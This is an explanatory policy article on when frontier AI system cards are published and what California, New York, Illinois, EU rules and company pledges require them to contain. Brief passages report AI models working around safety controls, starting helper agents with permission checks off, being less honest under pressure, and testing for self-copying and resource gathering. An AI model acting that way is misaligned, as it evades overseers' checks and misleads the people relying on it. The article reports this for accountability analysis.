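# Publication deadlines and minimum content rules for frontier model system cards

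## What a system card is and how it could restrain a release

A system card is a public safety report on one AI model or product. The company that built the model writes the card and usually publishes it with the release. A typical card contains safety test results, a description of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and some account of why the company judged the model fit to release. Some developers, including Google, call much the same document a model card. The cards that matter most for public safety cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them.

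Developers have pledged to publish a card at or before each major release, and lawmakers have begun to require one. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice give a fuller document, the Model Report, to the European Commission's AI Office. Even so, some cards have come out weeks late or with little in them, and some models have been released without one. Even a punctual and thorough card may not affect a release if the company has already made its decision before anyone else reads the card.

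### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one or two pages. Mitchell and colleagues complained that errors came to light only after companies had put models to use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she later showed with other researchers that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Electronics makers ship their components with datasheets on how each part performs under different conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted something similar for models. Their card lists the developer and version, the intended and out-of-scope uses, the test data and the performance measures, with results broken down by group, such as age,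 sex and skin type. They filled in two cards as examples, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that flags toxic comments.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists many kinds of reader, including policymakers and people whom a model affects without their consent, but it focuses mainly on adopters deciding whether to use a model for a particular job. A card published with the model is in time for that decision. The paper's proposed list of sections includes none on the developer's own decision to release the model.

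In 2022, Meta broadened the subject of these cards from a single model to a whole system. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), Meta argued that risk arises from the combination of data, model and product, so describing the model alone leaves out too much. An early Meta card covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed, which involves many models and product choices.

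OpenAI began using the name for general-purpose AI with the *GPT-4 System Card*, published alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. It had already published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2, which is linked in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (OpenAI, 2023). A reader on the forum LessWrong put the GPT-4 card's length at 60 pages (in the thread *GPT-4*). The card covered false statements, weapons and cyberattacks. It also described a preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The group concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI warned that the card was "not comprehensive" and that it had picked the examples by hand. In the card for GPT-4's image features later that year, OpenAI (2023) described its tests as a way to study the model's "fitness for deployment", which concerns the developer's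 decision to release a model, a subject the 2018 proposal had not addressed.

A current card can be enormous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, runs past 200 pages. The two names stand for one model with two levels of safeguards: Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos goes only to vetted users. The card covers seven areas:

- catastrophic risks under Anthropic's own safety policy
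- skill at cyberattacks
- responses to harmful requests
- safety when the model uses tools and acts on its own
- alignment, meaning whether the model does what its makers and users intend
- the welfare of the model itself
- general capabilities

Other cards are brief. Google DeepMind describes its *Model cards* collection as "simple, structured overviews", and its card for Gemini 3.7 Flash refers the reader to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and more on known limitations. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that developers share no standard format, which makes cards hard to compare.

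System cards vary, and so do their readers, who all depend on a document whose contents the company controls. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) lists users looking for limits, business customers looking for assurance, safety researchers comparing test methods, and journalists and policymakers who need claims they can cite. Independent commentators do much of the close reading. One of them, thezvi, wrote in *GPT 5.5* that he starts from the card whenever there is one, and called OpenAI's "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

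### How a release runs

Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and test several of them. To measure dangerous skills, they often prefer a version without safeguards, because refusals hide how much a model knows. Anthropic took several of its biological-weapons scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacked safeguards, and ran other tests on the final one. OpenAI also tested several versions of GPT-4. After training ended in August 2022, more than 50 experts helped probe early versions of the model and precursors of the one released to the public. OpenAI's own staff tested the launch version on March 10, 2023, the same month it was released.

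Outsiders can sometimes infer the most time a developer could have spent on testing. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's knowledge of the world extends to June 2026. The final version therefore cannot be older than June, so all testing of it had to fit into the three months, at most, before September 1.

The developer next compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, starts by identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. A model that reaches such a level, called a capability threshold, needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It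 reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Biologists who worked with the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. From this and much other evidence, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that it should treat the model as having reached CB-1 and that the model fell short of CB-2. No formula derives this conclusion from the scores, so it depended on how people weighed them, and others might have weighed them differently.

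The developer then decides whether to release the model. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group determined, according to Samadi, that o3 and o4-mini had not reached the company's "High" threshold in any tracked category. Frameworks can also contain a release rule. Samadi notes that the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used for the GPT-4o card barred deployment of any model that still posed a high risk after safeguards. The decision statement is the part of a card that sets out which release rule the developer applied, what the evidence showed, who decided and why. A card can contain hundreds of pages of test results and still cover those four points poorly.

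Release comes in stages. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, often begins first. The Fable 5.1 card, for example, includes findings from monitoring Anthropic's own use of the model. External deployment begins when anyone outside the company gets access, including through a preview or a programming interface. Developers later release variants of the same model, such as a fine-tuned version or one with more computing time per answer. The publication lag is the number of days from the first external deployment to the card's publication. A rule can also set a waiting period, a fixed time that must pass between publishing or filing the card and releasing the model.

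OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities 27 days before releasing the model, but did not publish the system card before the release. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, based on tests from the previous few days. In a later update, also before the release, it promised further details of its safety testing in the system card "at launch". It released the model on September 3 and reported the same day, in its *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra had met the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

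Anthropic's stated practice is likewise to publish a card "alongside each model release". A card published on release day records a decision the company has already made. The September card reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often, but readers could learn this only once the model was out. The decision also came before the card in April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published one for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had chosen not to make generally available.

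A system card published on release day can still be useful. Customers can decline the model, and critics can press for better safeguards or for a different approach next time. Managers who know that a bad result will be public on launch day also have a reason to fix the problem first, but only if they cannot leave the result out of the card.

### What an outsider can check

If a developer has promised a system card, an outsider can ask whether it appeared on time, whether it contains the required items, and whether its statements are true. Each question is harder to answer than the one before.

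Checking whether a system card was published on time requires the model's release date and the date the card first appeared. Fortune (2025) could report in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its promised card because no card had been published. When a card exists, the records of its publication date can be poor. Google DeepMind's list has one column for the date a card was "published or updated", so a date in it does not prove when the card first appeared. Developers also revise their cards. OpenAI (2026) edited the Astra card on September 22 and again on September 29, when it added an appendix on a new line of agents that run on the model. The changelog in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) has an entry from February 10, 2026, in which the company corrected the wording of one of its commitments from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future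 frontier models". Changelogs like these let a checker work out what the card contained on release day.

Checking a system card's contents requires a list of required items and someone to go through it. This is harder when an item is included but has little substance. For example, a rule that requires a section on known limitations has to specify whether a short paragraph with a reference to the previous model's card is enough. Otherwise, the checker and the developer will argue about it afterwards.

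Outsiders have trouble checking whether a card is accurate because the evidence sits inside the company. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. It reports that in internal use Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or started helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Nobody without the logs can confirm that figure. Outside testing helps in places. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, produced findings consistent with Anthropic's view that the model poses a low risk in automating AI research. Close reading also helps a little. In its summary of the weapons and autonomy findings, Anthropic states that all evaluations "in this section" used the final version of the model, but two pages later it explains that several scores came from an earlier one. The first statement may refer only to the summary. Working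 out whether the mismatch matters would take the model and the test records.

In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi argues that a serious system card lets an outside reader follow the path from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. This test is stricter than checking whether a card includes the required contents, but a card with false numbers could still pass. To pass, the company would at least have to make specific claims that a later leak, incident or audit could contradict.

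Publication is worth demanding because anyone with a web browser can check whether a company published a card with the promised items on or before the day of release, without access to the model or to trade secrets. By contrast, no observation can show that a company has broken a promise to "take safety seriously." Competitors can also check the card, and that may matter more. A company that delays a launch by three weeks to finish its tests falls behind if its rivals do not delay. It cannot see their testing, but it can see when their cards came out and what was in them, and it will accept a delay more readily if it can see that its rivals are accepting delays too.

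One objection is that companies will do well on whatever outsiders can check and put less effort into the rest. A deadline alone favours a thin card published on time over a careful one published a week later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, addresses this concern with the phrase "trust but verify". It calls for industry to publish information to clear standards and for independent means of verifying the safety claims in it. Publication gives verifiers a definite claim to check.

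### Four conditions for a card that restrains

For a card to affect the decision to release, four conditions have to hold together.

1. The card covers the release. A developer that can call a model "experimental", or treat it as a minor variant of an older one, can ship it with no card at all.
2. The card arrives while the decision can still change. This means before external deployment, and early enough for someone to read it and respond.
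3. The card carries enough to judge the decision. Test scores alone do not suffice, because the reader also needs the threshold, the version of the model that the developer tested, the safeguards and the reasoning that connects them.
4. The card reaches someone able to act, whether a regulator, a company board or a large customer who can refuse to buy.

A release can meet one of these conditions and miss another. OpenAI's August notice about Astra came early enough for a response, but the company held back the details of its safety and alignment testing until the system card, which came out the same day as the model.

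## What the pledges and laws require

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model, which met the deadline in California's SB 53. None of the pledges and laws below requires a developer to publish a card before release day, and the oldest pledges set no deadline. The pledges and laws differ more on content than on timing. Some give a loose list of topics, while the European Union's code calls for a full account of why the company decided to release the model. That account goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

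### What companies have pledged

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first is to test "all major public releases of new models within scope" with red teams, people inside and outside the company who try to make a model do harm. The companies also promised to publish a report on every significant new public release, covering the safety tests they ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of the adversarial testing they used to judge whether it was fit to deploy. They could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose.

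This commitment has no deadline, so a company that released a model in March and the report in May could claim to have kept its promise. Critics could reply that a report on fitness for deployment is of little use two months after deployment, but their argument would rest on the commitment's purpose, since its wording does not rule out the delay.

The Group of Seven countries followed in October 2023 with a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. It calls for a transparency report on every significant new release. Its list of what the report should cover is longer and includes risks to human rights and privacy. The items are only examples, so a developer can omit one and still claim to follow the code. The code also calls on developers to keep their reports up to date, but it too sets no date for the first version.

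Sixteen companies, including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, but this deadline did not cover system cards. For individual models, the companies only affirmed the practice of reporting capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their frameworks, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They said they would share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

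In the Seoul commitments, companies also undertook not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The White House commitments have no such rule. The Seoul text does not require companies to publish how they applied the rule to each model, so anyone checking whether a company kept its promise depends on what it chooses to put in the card.

### What companies' own frameworks add

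OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework came close to promising a decision statement. For major deployments, OpenAI committed to publishing the scope of its testing, its results in each risk category it tracks, its reasons for deploying, and any other decisive facts. For models past the "High" threshold, it would also describe the safeguards. The framework let OpenAI redact or summarize this material and set no deadline for publishing it.

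In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deploys a model. The other frameworks of that year were looser. Google DeepMind's dealt mainly with informing governments if a model reached a threshold and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety, and it set no deadline for a public card. Meta's listed model cards as one way the company shares information about its models. xAI's mentioned sharing benchmark results when the company makes a major release.

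A company used to be able to break promises in its published framework without legal consequences. SB 53 changed this for large developers, which must now "comply with" the framework they publish. If a developer promises in its framework to publish its reasons for each deployment, California can probably treat a system card that omits them as a breach, even though the statute itself doesn't require them. The prospect of enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

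A company can also change its framework. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a materially modified version with a justification. On that wording, a developer could drop a publication promise, release a model under the new terms, and publish the change and its justification up to 30 days after making it. A rule that relies on company frameworks for its contents therefore also needs to say that a change applies only to models released after the developer has published it.

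### California

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website no later than when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The law does not require publication before deployment and allows no grace period afterward. The developer does not have to send the report to any agency.

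The contents depend on the size of the company. Every frontier developer, which roughly means anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, must publish seven items:

- the address of its website
- a way for a person to communicate with it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
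- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of these requires a safety test. Companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their own framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework. All of this can go in the developer's system card.

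The four summaries are narrow because of how SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. SB 53 would let a developer omit such a finding unless its assessment of catastrophic risk relied on it. The White House commitments are broader, since they refer to fairness and bias, but unlike SB 53 they set no deadline.

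The law also requires companies to disclose little about the release decision in the report. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". The report need only summarize the steps the company took to fulfil the framework, including this review. Readers can therefore expect to learn that a review took place, but the law does not require the company to disclose who conducted it, what they concluded or why.

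SB 53 also covers internal deployment. A large developer's published framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house, and how it manages catastrophic risk from that use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are the closest SB 53 comes to giving officials early notice of a dangerous model, because internal use often begins before release. But their schedule isn't tied to model releases, so a company could start using a model internally, assess it and release it between two summaries.

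### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating amendments. These brought it closer to California's law, as Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

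The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the earlier article. Its rule on transparency reports matches California's almost word for word, with the same due date, seven items and four summaries. It omits California's sentence encouraging, but not requiring, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice. New York is more demanding about the framework. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles matters such as thresholds and safeguards, while a California framework must only describe how the company "approaches" them. The transparency report summarizes assessments made under the framework, so a detailed framework gives readers more to compare those summaries with.

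Illinois passed its own version, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in 2026. It repeats the seven items and the four summaries, and it also requires large developers to provide the summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". The act does not define a set of fields, so a file with one sentence under each heading would probably comply. Even so, a researcher could automatically collect every large developer's entries and see which companies used no outside evaluators.

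The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act sets no later date for transparency reports, so on its wording that requirement applies from 2027. During that first year, a large developer must summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have. This should matter little, since California already requires the same companies to have one. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each large developer's compliance every year, in an audit that also covers its transparency reports.

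New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the state. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. New York requires a new one every two years and Illinois every year, with earlier renewal if the details change. Neither state makes the transparency report a condition of release, and New York does not receive a copy. Both laws also require the statement to contain all the information the state office requires. It is unclear whether an office could use that wording to ask for safety information. If it could, it could make providing that information a condition of release.

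Like California, New York and Illinois require quarterly summaries on internal use, but they give the regulator more say over the schedule. New York's office must agree to any other schedule a developer proposes, while in California the developer only has to specify a reasonable one and notify the state in writing. Illinois also requires its emergency management agency to agree, but the provision is loosely worded and may require agreement only for updates. New York and Illinois both exempt the summaries from their freedom of information laws.

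### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, distinguishes what companies report to the regulator from what they publish. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the EU AI Act's requirements for the most capable models and show by other means that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

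A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the European market. The report describes the model and its behaviour, documents how the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks, and includes any reports by independent outside evaluators. It also contains what amounts to a decision statement, in which the company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, set out the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed.

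The code permits a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime the company must file an interim report that justifies its decision to proceed and describes any material changes in the risks. The company can therefore submit the supporting documentation after the release, but it must give its reasoning by the release date. This order is sensible because a company must have its reasons on the day it decides, while writing up hundreds of tests may take longer. It also leaves the AI Office in a weak position for up to three weeks, because it has the company's conclusion but little evidence to test it against.

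The public receives less information than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level, and the company may remove sensitive material. People in the EU may therefore have a weaker claim to see a system card than people in California, even though the AI Office receives far more information than any California agency does.

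### The instruments side by side

The table covers reports on individual models. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic refer to the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Due date | Required contents | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Signatories, voluntarily | None | Safety tests, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, adversarial testing | Public |
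| G7 code of conduct (October 2023) | Developers that adopt it, voluntarily | None | Examples only, including risks to safety, society and human rights | Public |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Signatories, voluntarily | None for models; February 2025 for frameworks | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses | Public, with more detail for governments |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | OpenAI | None | Scope and results of tests, reasons for deploying, safeguards above "High" | Public |
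| Anthropic's policy (May 2025) | Anthropic | When it deploys a model | Summaries of capability and safeguards reports | Public |
| California's SB 53 (from January 2026) | Frontier developers, with more for those above $500 million in revenue | Before or at deployment | Seven basic items; four risk summaries from large developers | Public |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | Public |
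| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California, with the summaries in machine-readable form | Public |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | By market release; full report up to 15 business days later if an interim one is in | Model description, risk assessment, safeguards, outside evaluations, reasons for proceeding | AI Office; summary for the public where necessary |

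More rules may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), the draft would turn the states' approach to frontier models into national law and block certain state laws on AI development for three years, but leave much of the existing state legislation in place. An executive order from President Trump has adopted a voluntary standard for frontier AI safety that resembles the state model.

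*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. This is a good reason not to write specific tests into law, since a statute that listed particular virology tests, for instance, could be out of date within a year. It is a weaker reason not to require a company to identify the version it tested, the threshold it applied and the person who approved the release, since that information will be relevant whatever the next model can do.

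### The weakest report that satisfies SB 53

A made-up example shows how little California's wording demands. Suppose that a developer with revenue well above $500 million releases a text model and wants to publish as little as the law allows. Its report might read as follows:

1. Website: the company's home page.
2. Contact: an email address.
3. Release date: March 2, 2027.
4. Languages: English, Spanish and French.
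5. Output: text.
6. Intended uses: general assistance with writing, research and programming.
7. Restrictions: users must follow our usage policy.
8. Assessments: under our framework, we tested the model for help with weapons, for cyberattacks and for loss of control.
9. Results: the model did not reach any threshold in our framework.
10. Third-party evaluators: none took part.
11. Other steps: our safety committee reviewed the results and our safeguards before deployment.

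The whole report is fewer than 100 words. Items 1 and 2 give a reader almost no information, and the law does not require the company to answer the emails it receives. Item 3 is more useful because it records the company's own release date, which an outsider can compare with the date the report appeared. Item 5 covers only output, so the full entry for a model that accepts photographs and audio and can control a computer could be "text".

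Item 7 is the riskiest basic item for the company because the report must contain any general restrictions on use, and merely mentioning a policy on another page may not be enough. A cautious lawyer would copy the main prohibitions into the report, which would add perhaps a paragraph. It may also not be enough for a card to refer readers to an earlier model's card for some of its contents, as Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash does for acceptable uses.

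Items 8 and 9 are the parts of the report that could help a reader judge the release, but they leave out the scores, the thresholds, the checkpoint the company tested and the safeguards in place during the tests. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, for example, sets out the mixed evidence behind its conclusion on chemical and biological weapons. A minimal report could accurately reduce those pages to a statement that the model reached CB-1, the lower threshold, but not CB-2, and readers would not be able to tell that the judgment had been close.

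Item 10 is lawful because the statute requires a developer to disclose the extent of outside involvement, which can be zero. Item 11 records that a review took place but omits the reasoning. The report would read the same if the committee had split four to three, or had approved the release on condition that the company fix a weakness within a month.

The laws may require somewhat more than this example suggests. None of the three state laws defines "summary", and a court could decide that a single sentence does not summarize months of testing. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If the model had passed one threshold test and failed the rest, item 9 could be misleading even if the company's overall conclusion was defensible. The company may also have to publish more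 if it promised to do so in its framework.

Even a minimal report has to include the main result. If OpenAI had published one for Astra, it would still have needed to disclose that the model had met the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, because that was the result of an assessment under its framework. A customer or legislator can act on that fact without seeing the underlying scores. The law is weaker when a company reports that its model fell short of a threshold and readers cannot tell how far short.

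A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less can lawfully end its report at item 7. The report could contain only contact details, a date, some languages and a line about intended uses, even if the company had tested the model for weapons risks and found serious problems. The California Legislature acknowledges this gap in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), noting that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

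## Deciding which releases need a card

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. In practice, the developer decides whether a release fits that description, and rules on deadlines and contents have no effect on releases it puts in another category. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and it has released Pro versions of several later models without testing them as fully as the standard versions.

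### Possible triggers

The simplest trigger is the amount of computing power used in training. The California Legislature set the line at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the improved version is a frontier model even though neither stage alone reaches the line.

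A company knows its computing budget before training starts, so it can plan for the card. But outsiders usually cannot see the figure, and it is only a rough guide to danger. It leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer questions, which matters for the Pro models discussed below. A company that finds a way to train with less computing power can also build a more capable model without crossing the threshold. The law provides for a yearly review. By January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, considering whether outsiders could verify which models the law covers.

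The 2023 White House commitments applied to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. This relative trigger directs attention to models that can do something new and spares companies that are only catching up. But it also means that whether a model needs a card depends on what competitors have released. If one company releases a very strong model on Monday, a rival's slightly weaker model needs no card on Tuesday, even if it is far more dangerous than anything the rival has released before. The trigger also misses a model that is average overall but exceptional at finding flaws in software.

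SB 53 covers any new or "substantially modified" frontier model, so developers don't have to compare their models with rivals'. Anthropic has proposed similar wording for a federal law. It is hard to decide how much modification is substantial. SB 53 leaves this to large developers, whose frameworks must describe how they decide. Google reassesses a later version of a model for dangerous capabilities if the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

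To apply the first condition, Google compares the new version with the last fully assessed checkpoint, so a series of small improvements since then can add up to a large one. The second condition gives Google more discretion because it depends on what the company believes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, is vaguer. It provides for lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", such as the release of an updated model. It also says OpenAI will update the Model Report it gives the EU if further training changes a model's capabilities enough to undermine the case for accepting its risks. It does not explain how OpenAI decides whether a modified model needs a new transparency report in California.

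Lawmakers could instead set numerical thresholds. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Anyone with the training records could apply this rule. But it would miss a small amount of inexpensive training on dangerous material, which can greatly change a model's behaviour.

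A rule can also rely on the developer's own description and require a card for anything the company calls a frontier model or a major release. OpenAI's 2025 promise to publish its reasons for "major deployments" works this way. Such a rule can be applied without confidential figures, but the company can avoid it by choosing a different word. The company's advertising is a better guide, because it has a commercial reason to announce that a model has improved and outsiders can read the announcement.

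Finally, a rule could require a card when a release scores higher on tests of dangerous skills, by a set margin, than the company's last model with a card. This would cover gains from any source, including extra computing time per answer. But a developer would have to run the tests to learn whether it needs a card, so it could avoid the requirement by not testing. Anthropic (2026) has proposed covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, along with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. The financial thresholds make sense because outsiders can estimate a company's revenue without testing its models.

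### GPT-4.1

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models aimed mainly at programmers, a spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate system card. OpenAI also told customers that GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4o, an earlier model that did have a card. Critics replied that this made a safety report more necessary, since a more capable model can do more harm.

OpenAI had previously published safety reports for its fine-tuned models, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI sells such tests, so it had an interest in finding a problem, but OpenAI had published no GPT-4.1 card for readers to compare with SplxAI's result.

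OpenAI also updated its Preparedness Framework that month. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticized the new version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

OpenAI had a reasonable case. In the same month it released o3, a stronger reasoning model that, according to its OpenAI card, fell short of the "High" threshold in every tracked category. GPT-4.1 probably did too. OpenAI could have made that argument in one page, with a few scores to support it. But the argument would not have answered SplxAI's finding about how readily the model went along with harmful requests, because a model can be weaker than o3 and still be easier to misuse than GPT-4o.

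Frontier status was a poor test of whether customers needed a card for GPT-4.1. A company that replaces one model with another should report whether the safeguards got worse, even if the new model is far from the frontier.

### The Pro models

OpenAI sells Pro versions of some models to people who will pay and wait for the best possible answers. A Pro version appears to use the same trained model as the standard one. Software around the model, often called scaffolding, runs several attempts at a question in parallel and selects the best. If so, the company has changed how it uses the model without training it further.

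OpenAI published no separate card for o3-pro in 2025. It referred readers to the o3 card for full safety details, saying that both products used the same underlying model. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, it should have said so. Another critic wanted to see o3-pro's scores on the same charts as o3's, since the scores had presumably changed.

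The GPT-5 card, published that August, gave a fuller explanation. OpenAI described its results for GPT-5 Thinking as "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not repeat most of the tests. It did run its biological tests on the Pro version, because GPT-5 Thinking was already close to the "High" threshold in biology and extra parallel computing could raise scores further.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025. Two outside researchers later tested it by accident on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, spending about $6,000 before noticing that they had selected Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Its scores were noticeably higher. On questions about scientific figures, Pro without tools scored around 78%, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. The researchers looked for published safety results to compare with theirs and found none for Pro. Because Opus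 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026, they guessed that for about two months the strongest system for some biology tasks with dangerous uses had no public safety tests.

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro with a card that covered only Thinking. From the benchmark scores OpenAI did publish, the same researchers concluded that Pro was probably the best system in the world in several areas. They also expected it to lead on virology tests, though they had not run them. Their comparison was weakened by a near tie among the leading models, at about 94%, on one set of expert science questions, and by differences in the tools companies had given their models. They thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's safeguards.

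The researchers first presented the missing GPT-5.4 Pro card as something nobody had noticed. After readers pointed them to the o3-pro note and the GPT-5 card, they acknowledged that the problem went back at least to o3-pro, that others had raised it before, and that Pro was probably scaffolding around the Thinking model. They kept their main recommendation that small independent teams test new models soon after release. The GPT-5 card showed that OpenAI sometimes considered separate tests of Pro worthwhile, but outsiders could not tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro was another such case or whether OpenAI had tested it privately.

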